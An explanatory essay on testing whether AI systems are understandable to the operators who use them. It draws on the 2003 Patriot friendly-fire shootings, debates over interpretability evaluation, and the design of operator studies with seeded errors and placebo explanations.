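# Testing whether AI systems are understandable with the operators who will use them

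## What it means for an operator to understand an AI system

Many AI systems produce a warning, a score or a recommended action, and a person decides what to do about it. A fraud analyst decides whether to block a flagged payment. An intensive-care doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose risk score has risen, and a battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during a fight, decides whether to fire on a track on a screen. People who read a system's output and act on it as part of their job are its operators. Developers often tell operators that a system is "interpretable" or "explainable", but whether operators understand it is an empirical question. One way to answer it is an operator study, an experiment in which real operators use the system to do their real task or a close simulation of it.

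Understandability is how well a given operator, doing a given task, can tell what a system's output means, predict what the system will do and notice when it is wrong. It can change with the system, the operator or the task. A statistician may follow a fraud model that baffles the analyst who works with it every day. The same analyst may understand the model well enough to sort a queue of alerts but not well enough to explain to a customer why it blocked a payment. A claim that a model is understandable is therefore incomplete unless it names the operator and the task.

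An operator may understand what an output means, why the system produced it, or when it is likely to be wrong, without understanding the other two. A doctor who sees a sepsis score of 0.8 may know that it means an 80 per cent chance of sepsis but not which measurements drove it. Or she may know the measurements but not that the model does badly on patients who have just left surgery. A nurse who knows nothing about how the model works may have learnt from months of false alarms to ignore the score whenever a sensor slips. Knowing when the output is wrong matters most for safety, because that is when the operator is supposed to correct the system.

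### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a control van supervises. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The computer applied criteria that engineers had programmed into it, so the opacity of machine learning was not a factor. But like any operator of an AI system, the crews had to judge whether to believe a machine's classification.

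The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming directly at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its own crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

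The crew read the symbol correctly, but the criteria behind it were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending without a transponder reply met them. The inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. An operator who knew that would have had a reason to wait, though waiting is dangerous if the missile is real.

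Accounts of the second shooting, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, conflict. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives one version in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing and commanders would get a second look. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. The director either did not know what his order would set off or did not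 remember it under pressure.

According to US Central Command's summary of its own investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In this account, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and their matching reports made all of them "increasingly confident". The two versions imply different failures of understanding. In Hawley's, an officer failed to predict what the system would do when he changed one setting. Central Command's version implies instead that several crews failed to notice a wrong output and took agreement between readings as proof that the readings were right. The public record does not show which version is correct.

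*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews two decades of assessments from MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting systems to the soldiers who use them. Operational tests, which are trials with typical users under realistic conditions, had already shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it. The developers assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment".

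Hawley attributes part of the fault to how evaluators collected their evidence. They relied on self-report, using questionnaires and interviews to ask participants how well they understood or liked a system. Operators who are new to a function "don't know what they don't know", so they cannot report the gaps in their understanding. When the Army tested a software upgrade after the war, testers still treated operator performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover. The unit in that test had not reached the level of skill that the trial required, so a bad outcome could reflect the software, the crew or both. Conditions like those behind the 2003 shootings recurred during the test, but the request to release the upgrade mostly ignored them. Better testing would therefore not have been enough without someone obliged to act on the results.

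Hawley has a stake in this account, since he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and his later reports vindicate that warning. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless reached a similar view of the operators' part. It found that the protocol was largely automatic, that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the displays were poorly suited to the conditions. It recommended more operator involvement and control. It also stressed that the shootings came from complex chains of failures, often with too little data to establish exact causes, and that the identification system had performed very poorly. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry concluded that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the engagement, whatever the crew understood.

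The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, too. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, but those nine arrived among about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The base rate, meaning how often an event occurs in real use, was about one hostile missile to more than 4,000 friendly flights. This matters for testing understanding because an operator who always trusts the display does well in a drill full of missiles. Over Iraq, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, and someone had to be able to recognise it.

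### Interpretability, usability and trust

Researchers more often use the term "interpretability" than "understandability". Many use the definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017): "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition doesn't specify who must understand the system or what they need to do with it. The paper also observes that researchers often declare a whole class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then look for the most accurate model in that class. This treats interpretability as a property of the model alone, regardless of who uses it or for what task.

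Related terms do not help much in defining understanding. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing because the literature has no agreed way to tell them apart. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found that authors also use "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably with these terms. The important distinction is between claims about the model and claims about what particular people can do with it. A developer can establish by inspection that a model is a list of eight rules, but the claim that a battle manager can use those rules to spot a mistake is about the battle manager.

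Usability differs from understanding because a system can give people information that helps them accomplish a task, on a clear, quick display, without the operator knowing when that information is false. Trust is the operator's confidence in the system, and it can far exceed their understanding. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the 2003 shootings, complained of an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot crews. The result is usually called overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

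Not every system needs to be understood case by case. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt those whose errors have no serious consequences, and those that engineers have studied and validated so well in real use that people can rely on them despite some errors. They argue that explanation becomes necessary where the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, and a margin of error can express that, but it cannot account for a consideration left out of the problem statement. Patriot's broad criteria seem to have been incomplete in this way. They described missiles well enough but did not allow for a friendly jet returning with a failed transponder.

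In this field, an explanation is anything presented with an output to show why the system produced it. The most common type, according to Nauta and colleagues, is a ranked list of the inputs that most influenced a result. For a payment flagged as suspicious, the list might include an unusual country and a large sum. A heat map does the same for an image by colouring the regions that most affected the output. A decision tree lays out a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a result, so a reader can follow the branch a case took. A formal rule describes in logical notation what a system does under given conditions, sometimes over time, and experimenters have tested whether people read such rules correctly. Explanations can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole.

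An explanation can be convincing without being true. Nauta and colleagues recount work by Adebayo and others on heat maps, some of which looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model at all. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the bird. An explanation can also look absurd because it accurately shows that the model has learnt nonsense. This may be more useful to an operator than a convincing but false explanation, since it gives them a reason to doubt the output.

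### Three levels of evaluation

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In military writing, it means that a person makes all or most of the decisions, whereas a person "on the loop" monitors an automatic process and steps in when necessary. In research on explanations, as Zhang and colleagues show, it describes evaluation with human participants. In a human-in-the-loop evaluation of understandability, a person does the task with the system, whether the system leaves every decision to a person or hardly any. When Patriot was in automatic mode, its crew was on the loop at most, but the Army could still have tested what the crew understood.

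Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted such tests, along with those that use no people at all, into three levels.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher calculates a score for the explanation or the model, such as how few inputs it uses, without involving participants. This is quick and inexpensive, and needs no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for kinds of models that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable. They also allow it when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

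In human-grounded evaluation, real people perform a simplified task that should keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can stand in for operators, who are scarce and expensive. A researcher might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the system's output, whether or not that output is right. In a counterfactual version, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one.

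Operator studies belong to the level of application-grounded evaluation. Domain experts do the real task, or part of it, and the researcher measures whether the explanation improves their work, for instance by helping them identify more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. They call application-grounded evaluation the best way to show that a system works for a concrete application, but concede that it takes time, effort and a high standard of experimental design.

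The Patriot missile system shows how much results can differ between these levels. A computed measure might count the criteria in its classification logic. In a human-grounded test, students might see a flight profile and predict whether the computer would label it a missile. In an application-grounded test, trained crews would work at their consoles amid heavy friendly traffic, with a few false tracks added on purpose, and researchers would record whether they held fire. A short set of criteria could score well on the count, and students could learn to predict its labels perfectly, but crews with a minute to decide could still fire at friendly aircraft.

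Few researchers test their explanation methods with people of any kind. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced such a method. About one in five included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

Cheaper tests would be good enough if their results carried over to real work, but Doshi-Velez and Kim left open whether they do. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well a method had helped people do a task, such as how much a shallow decision tree had helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. In the meantime, they proposed factors that might make two tasks need similar explanations, including how much time a person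 has to read the explanation, the person's expertise, and whether the job requires a reason for one case or an understanding of the whole model.

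## Three views on how understandability should be tested

Researchers disagree about which level of evaluation is needed to support a claim that an AI system is understandable. Some hold that most of the testing can consist of calculations and simple experiments in which people such as students or paid online workers stand in for operators. Others hold that only a study with operators can support the claim. A third group would test how well the operator and the system perform together, and treat understanding as optional. These views overlap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim make arguments that support each of them.

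### The case for testing without operators

An operator usually can't tell whether a convincing explanation is true to the model just by reading it, but a calculation can help. Suppose a fraud model flags a payment, and the explanation ranks the country, the amount and the hour as the main reasons. Nauta and colleagues describe a check called incremental deletion, in which the researcher removes or alters the inputs one at a time, in ranked order, and records how far the model's score moves. If the ranking is right, the score should move faster than when the researcher removes inputs at random. In another check, the researcher scrambles the model's internal parameters and generates the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model had learnt, but a change doesn't prove that the original explanation was right.

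Anyone who has the model and the data can repeat computed measures like these. The measures can also be applied to thousands of explanations, which small changes of settings can produce and which no group of doctors could compare. A developer can even include such a score in the goals of training, so that the model learns to be easy to explain as well as accurate. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that they want scored separately, including correctness, compactness and continuity (similar cases should get similar explanations). A single verdict of "interpretable" would hide which of these a method lacks. They also cite critics who complain that researchers can rarely replicate user studies or compare their results, and that many of these studies rely on online platforms that pay workers poorly.

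A deeper objection to user tests is that they can confuse a correct explanation with a correct model. If the fraud model had learnt, through an accident in its training data, to flag customers with hyphenated surnames, a truthful explanation would list the hyphen first. Analysts would probably call that a bad explanation and prefer a false one that mentioned the country and the sum. In an experiment based on their preferences, the false explanation would then score better because it hid a fault in the model. Ancona and others, cited by Nauta and colleagues, argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect and penalise those that reflect the model more closely.

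This is a strong argument against tests that ask people which explanation they like. It is a weaker argument against an operator study that counts mistakes, because an analyst who sees the hyphen has a good reason to overrule the flag. But if the analysts in such a study did badly, the researcher would still not know whether the cause was the model, the explanation or the analysts. Checking the explanation against the model first rules out one of these causes.

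A formal specification is a set of rules written as formulas. One rule might be that a drone stays in its patrol zone until another drone relieves it. Each formula has one exact meaning, and a program called a model checker can prove whether the system could ever break it. Some researchers claim that such formulas, perhaps translated into something closer to ordinary language, also make the system interpretable to people. On this view, little is left to test, since the rules already specify what the system will do.

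When researchers do need people, stand-in participants have advantages besides their lower cost. A study with several hundred students can detect a difference between two kinds of explanation that a study with six intensive-care doctors would miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an abstract task gives the researcher control. For example, to learn which explanations people grasp under severe time pressure, the researcher can shorten the time while keeping the task equally difficult, which real work seldom allows. Nauta and colleagues also cite a warning from usability research that testing with users too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one.

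Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that computed measures work best where earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the measure itself. If someone has already shown that people can follow short lists of rules, a developer who makes such lists more accurate need not show it again. The earlier experiments can use lay people and simplified tasks, but a developer who relies on a score must still point to an experiment that justifies it.

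They also ask that the type of evaluation match the claim. A claim to have a better algorithm for producing short rule lists needs only computed measures. A claim about a tool for a particular application needs a test in that application, or at least an experiment with people on a closely related task. By this standard, results from students could support the claim that short rules tend to be readable, but counting the rules in a battle manager's console could not show that battle managers understand it.

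### The case for testing with operators

Ho Chit (Hosea) Siu, who works on AI at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, thinks researchers accept claims of interpretability too easily. He told MIT News (2023) that when someone claims a system is accurate, others ask "how accurate?" and "using what data?", and reject the claim if they get no answer. He wants the same scrutiny for claims of interpretability. The matching questions would be how well people understood the system, who those people were, and what they were trying to do.

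Siu's complaint applies to formal specifications. A formula can have a precise meaning without its readers understanding it, and he says almost nobody had checked whether they did. His team ran an experiment in which participants judged whether a robot following a set of rules would always win a game, and the results gave him little confidence in formal specifications.

Siu also co-wrote a larger survey of the field, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which compares an explanation to a signal. However carefully the sender prepares it, only the receiver's response shows whether it arrived. The paper applies this even to models that developers build with help from domain experts. Having one or two experts help design an explanation is poor evidence that their colleagues will follow it, and such experts can be badly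 overconfident about their own understanding.

The argument so far supports testing with people, but those people could be students. The case for operators is that expertise, workload, stakes and real data all change how someone reads an output. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders, while a lay reader sees two unrelated items. The clinician may also prefer a larger model that confirms facts she knows to a smaller one that leaves them out. An experiment with students could therefore lead a developer to cut details that the clinician would have used to catch a mistake.

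Workload can have the opposite effect, since an analyst with a long queue of alerts may never open an explanation that a paid participant with nothing else to do reads twice. Stakes are harder to reproduce. An online worker who misjudges a case loses a few cents, but if a doctor wrongly overrules a warning, a patient may die. It isn't clear whether that risk makes the doctor more careful with the output or more likely to obey it.

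*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) makes the related complaint that most explanation methods address benchmark problems with generic goals and no clear use or intended user. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) say that a convincing test needs a real task, real data, real users and a sound strategy of inference.

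The task must be one that people will do when the system is in use, and the measure of success must reflect what the organisation wants. Predicting a model's output is hardly ever anyone's job, so it fails the first requirement. Plain accuracy can be a poor measure because it counts all mistakes equally, and a shop loses far more by approving a large fraudulent payment than by querying a small honest one. The choices must also be realistic. At the online merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, an unsure analyst could pass a payment to a senior colleague, but an earlier experiment there had offered only "accept" and "reject".

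Real data come from the setting where the system will run. They are messy, with complicated relationships that may span thousands of inputs, and an explanation that works on a tidy example may fail on them. They also preserve the base rate. About 15 per cent of payments in the merchant's queue were fraudulent, but the earlier experiment had raised the share to half, which changes how suspicious an analyst should be.

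Real users are people who do the task for a living. They can understand the inputs an explanation mentions, and their unaided performance is the baseline the system has to beat.

Studies with genuine operators can still draw the wrong conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthesiologists used recorded operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The doctors did better with a system that gave both a prediction and an explanation than on their own. But the experiment had no condition in which they saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone may explain the improvement. A sound study needs that comparison, enough cases to detect an effect, and an analysis that allows for uncertainty. Meeting these requirements can change the result. When Amarasinghe and colleagues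 repeated the fraud experiment under more realistic conditions, they found no evidence that the explanations helped.

A common objection to testing with people is that they are biased and that representative samples are hard to assemble. Suh and colleagues answer that the data sets used to measure accuracy have the same problems, yet nobody gives them up for that reason. This answers the objection in principle but does not address the expense of testing with people. Thousands of researchers can reuse a data set for almost nothing once someone has collected it, while battle managers would have to come back for each new version of the software.

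### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues examined how many claims of explainability rest on any human evidence. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "explainable AI". Narrowing the search to papers that also mentioned testing or feedback by people left 253. The team read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some form of human study, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

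Nauta and colleagues had found a share of 22 per cent, which is about thirty times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from the teams' different search methods. The narrower search by Suh and colleagues found a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract announced "a user study with 40 participants", and used none of the listed phrases, would have counted as having no human study. So would a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of every paper in their review.

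The two teams also searched different literatures. Nauta and colleagues drew their papers on new explanation methods from twelve leading computer science conferences. The other team's total of 18,254 papers covers almost anything in English with the right keywords, including work that uses explanations for scientific discovery and does not consider operators.

The figure of 0.7 per cent is therefore best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7 per cent, but Nauta and colleagues found a rate of 22 per cent in a narrower set of papers. Suh and colleagues' result for the 237 papers that mentioned human feedback or evaluation in their titles or abstracts may be more reliable. Of these, 109 (46 per cent) did not test their method with people.

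Nauta and colleagues provide the more useful figure for operator studies. Only 23 per cent of the user studies they found involved experts in the field, which is roughly 16 of the 312 papers they reviewed, or 5 per cent. However, their review stops in 2020 and leaves out specialist conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are probably more common. Suh and colleagues did not count experts separately, but they noticed that many papers had recruited college students, some had relied on two or three experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Some evaluations only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

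Neither count shows that untested explanations fail or that tested ones work. Someone who favours cheaper tests could accept both counts and still argue that a new method can rely on earlier experiments, as Doshi-Velez and Kim allow. That argument holds only if those experiments exist and tested something similar. Nauta and colleagues found papers that skipped evaluation on the grounds that the model was "inherently interpretable", which is what such experiments are supposed to establish.

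### The case for testing performance alone

If an operator makes better decisions with a system than alone, one could question whether the operator needs to understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of this objection when they exempt well-validated systems from the need for explanation. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which they describe as working without human intervention. It is harder to decide whether understanding is needed when a system advises a person who must then make the decision.

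The ethicist Alex John London made the argument for medicine in 2019. He says the demand for explanation comes from an old ideal of expertise, in which experts know the causes of things and can use them to justify their decisions. Structural engineers come close to this ideal because they know nearly everything relevant about loads and materials, so they can explain why a bridge will stand. Causal knowledge in medicine is far less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium for decades to steady patients' moods, though how it works is still uncertain. A doctor's judgement about an unusual patient may also rest on associations that she can't fully put into words.

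London goes further and argues that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory implied that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a rationale. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate and miss more disease, and he concludes that careful testing of results should come before any demand for reasons.

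London's most instructive case is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die. The researchers, Caruana and colleagues, preferred a less accurate but transparent model whose weight for asthma they could correct by hand. London replies that the network was right about who was likely to die under standard care, but that using it to decide who needs care would be a mistake because nobody had validated it for that purpose. He would restrict each system to decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

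That reply is sound, but it relies on hospitals keeping to the restriction. A doctor who could see that asthma was lowering the score might catch the misuse before anyone had run the right trial. London's own proposals also give understanding a larger role than his conclusion suggests. He wants developers to state the validated uses of a system and to find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Those limits protect a patient only if the clinician knows them when treating that patient. She may know them without knowing how the model works, and an operator study could establish whether she knows them.

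Suh and colleagues also appeal to medicine. They say no drug company would sell a drug based only on biological principles and trials in mice, so developers should not release explanations that nobody has tested on users. But drug trials measure whether patients get better, not whether they understand the drug. Taken literally, the comparison supports London's view that trials of medical AI should measure outcomes that matter to patients. It supports Suh and colleagues only where a developer has claimed that people will understand the system, because that claim needs its own evidence.

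Frank Kendall, US Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, applied similar reasoning to weapons at a round table in July 2026. Once an AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it". According to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), he immediately added that "you got to be confident of that". He said the machine would have to start out better than a human at their best. His reasons were that operators are imperfect and that an AI never gets tired or afraid. He found it easy to imagine a perfect AI on a rifle range where targets pop up and the shooter must decide whether to fire. He also described flying in an AI-controlled F-16 that, in his judgement, matched the experienced pilot of the other aircraft and reliably pulled up at the minimum altitude.

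Neither example tests the decision he was talking about. On a range, someone has already decided which targets are hostile, and an aircraft can measure whether it is above a minimum altitude. The Patriot crews of 2003 had to decide what an object was when their computer's criteria did not allow for a friendly jet with a failed transponder.

Kendall still saw a role for both testing and operators. He said that the Air Force must verify that a tool works exactly as its designers intended, train operators to use it as intended and give them plenty of practice. He also wanted intensive simulation in which evaluators watch what operators decide and whether their interventions are necessary. Judging whether interventions are necessary also measures whether operators can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Kendall would use the results to decide when the human should step aside, but his experiment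 would closely resemble the one that advocates of operator studies want.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that experiments can answer. Experiments can test whether computed measures, student experiments and participants' own ratings predict even roughly how operators will do at work. If so, developers could involve operators only in a final check. Otherwise, large samples and easy repetition only make the wrong answer more precise. The case for formal rules likewise depends on whether people who read an exact rule draw the right conclusions from it.

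London and Kendall would want to know whether understanding a system improves an operator's decisions. The relevant comparison is between operators who understand the system and operators who have only its output, especially in cases where the output is wrong. Average performance can hide those cases. If a system is right 98 times in 100, an operator who accepts every output will score well but miss every error.

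They also rely on testing to find a system's serious failures before it enters use. That may be realistic for a scan that hospitals take thousands of times a week and can later check against a diagnosis. It is much less realistic for air defence, where Patriot misidentified only a few of tens of thousands of friendly flights. When a failure is too rare to show up in trials, the remaining safeguard is an operator who recognises it as it happens, and the operator may not have enough time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this doubt about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Researchers can measure how quickly a trained operator spots a wrong recommendation.

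## How a study with operators is designed

Suppose a company advertises a tool as explainable because it labels each track on a battle manager's screen as hostile or not hostile and shows a short explanation beside each label. To test that claim, researchers would seat battle managers at a realistic console, play them recorded tracks and watch what they do with the labels, some of which are wrong. Operators can do well in such a test without understanding the tool. It may be so accurate that accepting every label works, the cases may be easy, or the operators may be unusually suspicious because they know they are being tested. Much of the study's design is meant to rule out these explanations.

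### Turning the claim into a task

To test whether a system is understandable, researchers have to restate the claim as something an operator can do or fail to do. For the track-labelling tool, the claim might be that a qualified battle manager with 60 seconds per track, in normal traffic, rejects at least eight in ten wrong labels and accepts at least nine in ten right ones. The second threshold is needed because someone who rejected every label would catch every error but be useless. The figures should come from the job, for instance from how many misidentifications the air force could tolerate or how well battle managers do without the tool.

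The task in the study should depend on what the company claims operators understand. If it claims only that they know what a label means, researchers can ask what a battle manager may do about a track marked "hostile, 70 per cent". If it claims that they know why the tool chose the label, researchers can ask which sensor reading would have changed it. Little published work helps with this step. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) notes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but existing frameworks don't make clear which of these to measure for a particular system.

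### Choosing and training the operators

Participants should do the job now or have just qualified for it. A staff officer who last sat at a console ten years ago may know air defence well but lack the habits of current operators. Researchers should write down an entry requirement, such as a current qualification and a minimum number of console hours in the past year. They should also recruit both newcomers and veterans, because an explanation that helps one group may distract the other.

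Few published experiments would meet such a requirement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should and ignore it when they shouldn't. Twenty of them used lay people or paid online workers. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 healthcare papers from their review because the participants had no relevant knowledge. For example, people without medical training judged predictions of breast cancer. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied "operator trust" in a tool that flags cyberattacks on drones. They required their 57 participants to have experience with AI or machine learning, but not with protecting drones.

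Training should match what operators would get when the tool enters service. If they get too little, the study measures their unfamiliarity with the screen, and if they practise too much on similar cases, it measures their memory. A short test at the end of training can confirm that everyone has reached the required level. The unit in the Army's post-war Patriot trial had not reached it. After the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts pointed out that they had received no feedback, whereas at work they regularly heard which cases they had got wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a practice period with feedback in each condition, before the decisions used in the results.

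### Cases, time pressure and base rates

Researchers should use recordings of real cases whose outcome is known and that the developer did not use to build the model. They should draw them from the cases that reach the operator, which can be much harder than average. At the online merchant in the fraud experiment, the model approved about 82 per cent of payments by itself and rejected another 3 per cent, so analysts mostly saw the uncertain remainder. A random sample of all payments would have been far easier to judge than the ones they normally reviewed.

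The test should also include deadlines and interruptions. For a battle manager, these would include radio calls, other tracks to watch and a time limit that keeps running while she reads. Even professionals behave differently when the workload is light. One of the fraud analysts said the experiment was much less stressful than normal work because they had far fewer payments to review in the time available. At least some of the analysts also seem to have checked the explanations against the payment data, which they might not have had time to do at work. That would make the explanations seem slower to use, and perhaps more useful, than they would be at work.

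The base rates of both the event and the tool's errors matter. Keeping the tool's real error rate takes a lot of operators' time. If the tool mislabels 2 per cent of tracks, a session of 40 will contain less than one error on average. To meet ten errors, each battle manager would have to judge about 500 tracks, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each. Researchers therefore tend to add errors, but people who meet one every few minutes become warier than they would be at work. Nguyen and colleagues made 6 of their 20 alerts (30 per cent) wrong, although the underlying classifier had been wrong only about 19 per cent of the time in testing.

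One compromise is to run two kinds of session. A long session at the real error rate, with a few errors near the end, shows whether operators still notice a mistake after hours of correct labels. A short session with many errors provides enough of them to compare explanations, but researchers shouldn't present the share of errors caught in it as the share to expect in real use.

### Conditions and what they isolate

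A full design has four conditions: no AI, the AI's output only, the output with its explanation, and the output with a meaningless explanation.

Comparing "no AI" with "output only" shows what the tool's answers contribute. Comparing "output only" with "output and explanation" shows what the explanation adds, which the study of anaesthesiologists could not show. In the fraud experiment, analysts took about 79 seconds per payment with the payment data alone, 51 seconds when they also had the model's score, and 67 seconds when they had both the score and a ranked list of inputs from a method called TreeSHAP. The score saved about 28 seconds, and the explanation added 16 seconds back. Without the "output only" condition, the explanation would have seemed to save 12 seconds.

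The meaningless explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. Any text beside a label, whatever it says, may make people slow down or reassure them that the tool has reasons. Amarasinghe and colleagues made two placebos, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the time of the payment or the last two digits of an internet address. If operators do no better with a real explanation than with these, its content isn't helping them. Operators may recognize obvious nonsense and stop reading it, though, so a real explanation taken from a different case would make a harder test.

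Researchers can give each operator one condition or all of them. The second arrangement is usually better when there are few operators, because each person's results can be compared across conditions. Nobody should see the same case twice, and the cases should rotate so that each appears in every condition. The order of the conditions should also vary, since people learn and tire. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts and ran the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP the first of the explanations and the placebos last. Analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with the random list, and they suspect this was because the analysts had got better at ignoring explanations by the end.

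### Placing seeded errors

The best seeded errors are mistakes the tool made on past cases, because the explanation then comes from the same faulty calculation as the label. If researchers change a correct "hostile" label by hand, the explanation will still list reasons for "hostile" and reveal the error.

An operator must also have some chance of catching the error. Before the study, a few senior battle managers can review each case without the tool or a time limit. If even they can't tell from the information on the console that the label is wrong, a participant could miss the error whether or not they understood the tool. The researchers should still report how many of the tool's real mistakes are this hard to detect, since no explanation that relies on the operator's judgement will protect anyone from them.

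The errors should have several causes, such as a failed transponder, a faulty sensor or an aircraft type missing from the training data, and they should come at irregular intervals. The study also needs odd-looking cases in which the tool is right, because otherwise operators can do well by rejecting anything unusual. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the tool makes mistakes, but not how many or where. Afterwards, they should tell participants which labels were wrong, so that nobody applies a false lesson at work.

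Nguyen and colleagues went further and made the tool's stated confidence unrelated to its correctness. Some wrong alerts had high confidence and some correct ones had low confidence, so participants had to engage with the explanation instead of simply trusting the confident alerts. This design tests the explanation more strictly than it tests the tool, because it penalises operators for relying on the confidence figure, which is sensible if the figure is informative in real use.

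### Measures of understanding

In forward simulation, the score is the share of the tool's labels that the battle manager predicts correctly. She can score well without understanding the tool. If it labels 85 per cent of tracks "not hostile", she can score 85 per cent by always giving that answer. An explanation can also reveal the label, so including some new tracks without explanations helps to test whether she has learnt how the tool behaves. The larger weakness is that she can predict a label correctly without doubting it. For example, she may know that the tool will label a descending jet hostile and also believe that it is hostile.

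Error detection is the share of seeded errors that operators reject. Researchers should always report it with the share of correct outputs that operators reject. Error detection comes closest to what the job requires, but it mixes understanding of the tool with skill at the task, because an expert who never looks at the label will still catch many errors. The condition without AI gives a rough idea of how many, and asking operators why they rejected a label will reveal some lucky guesses.

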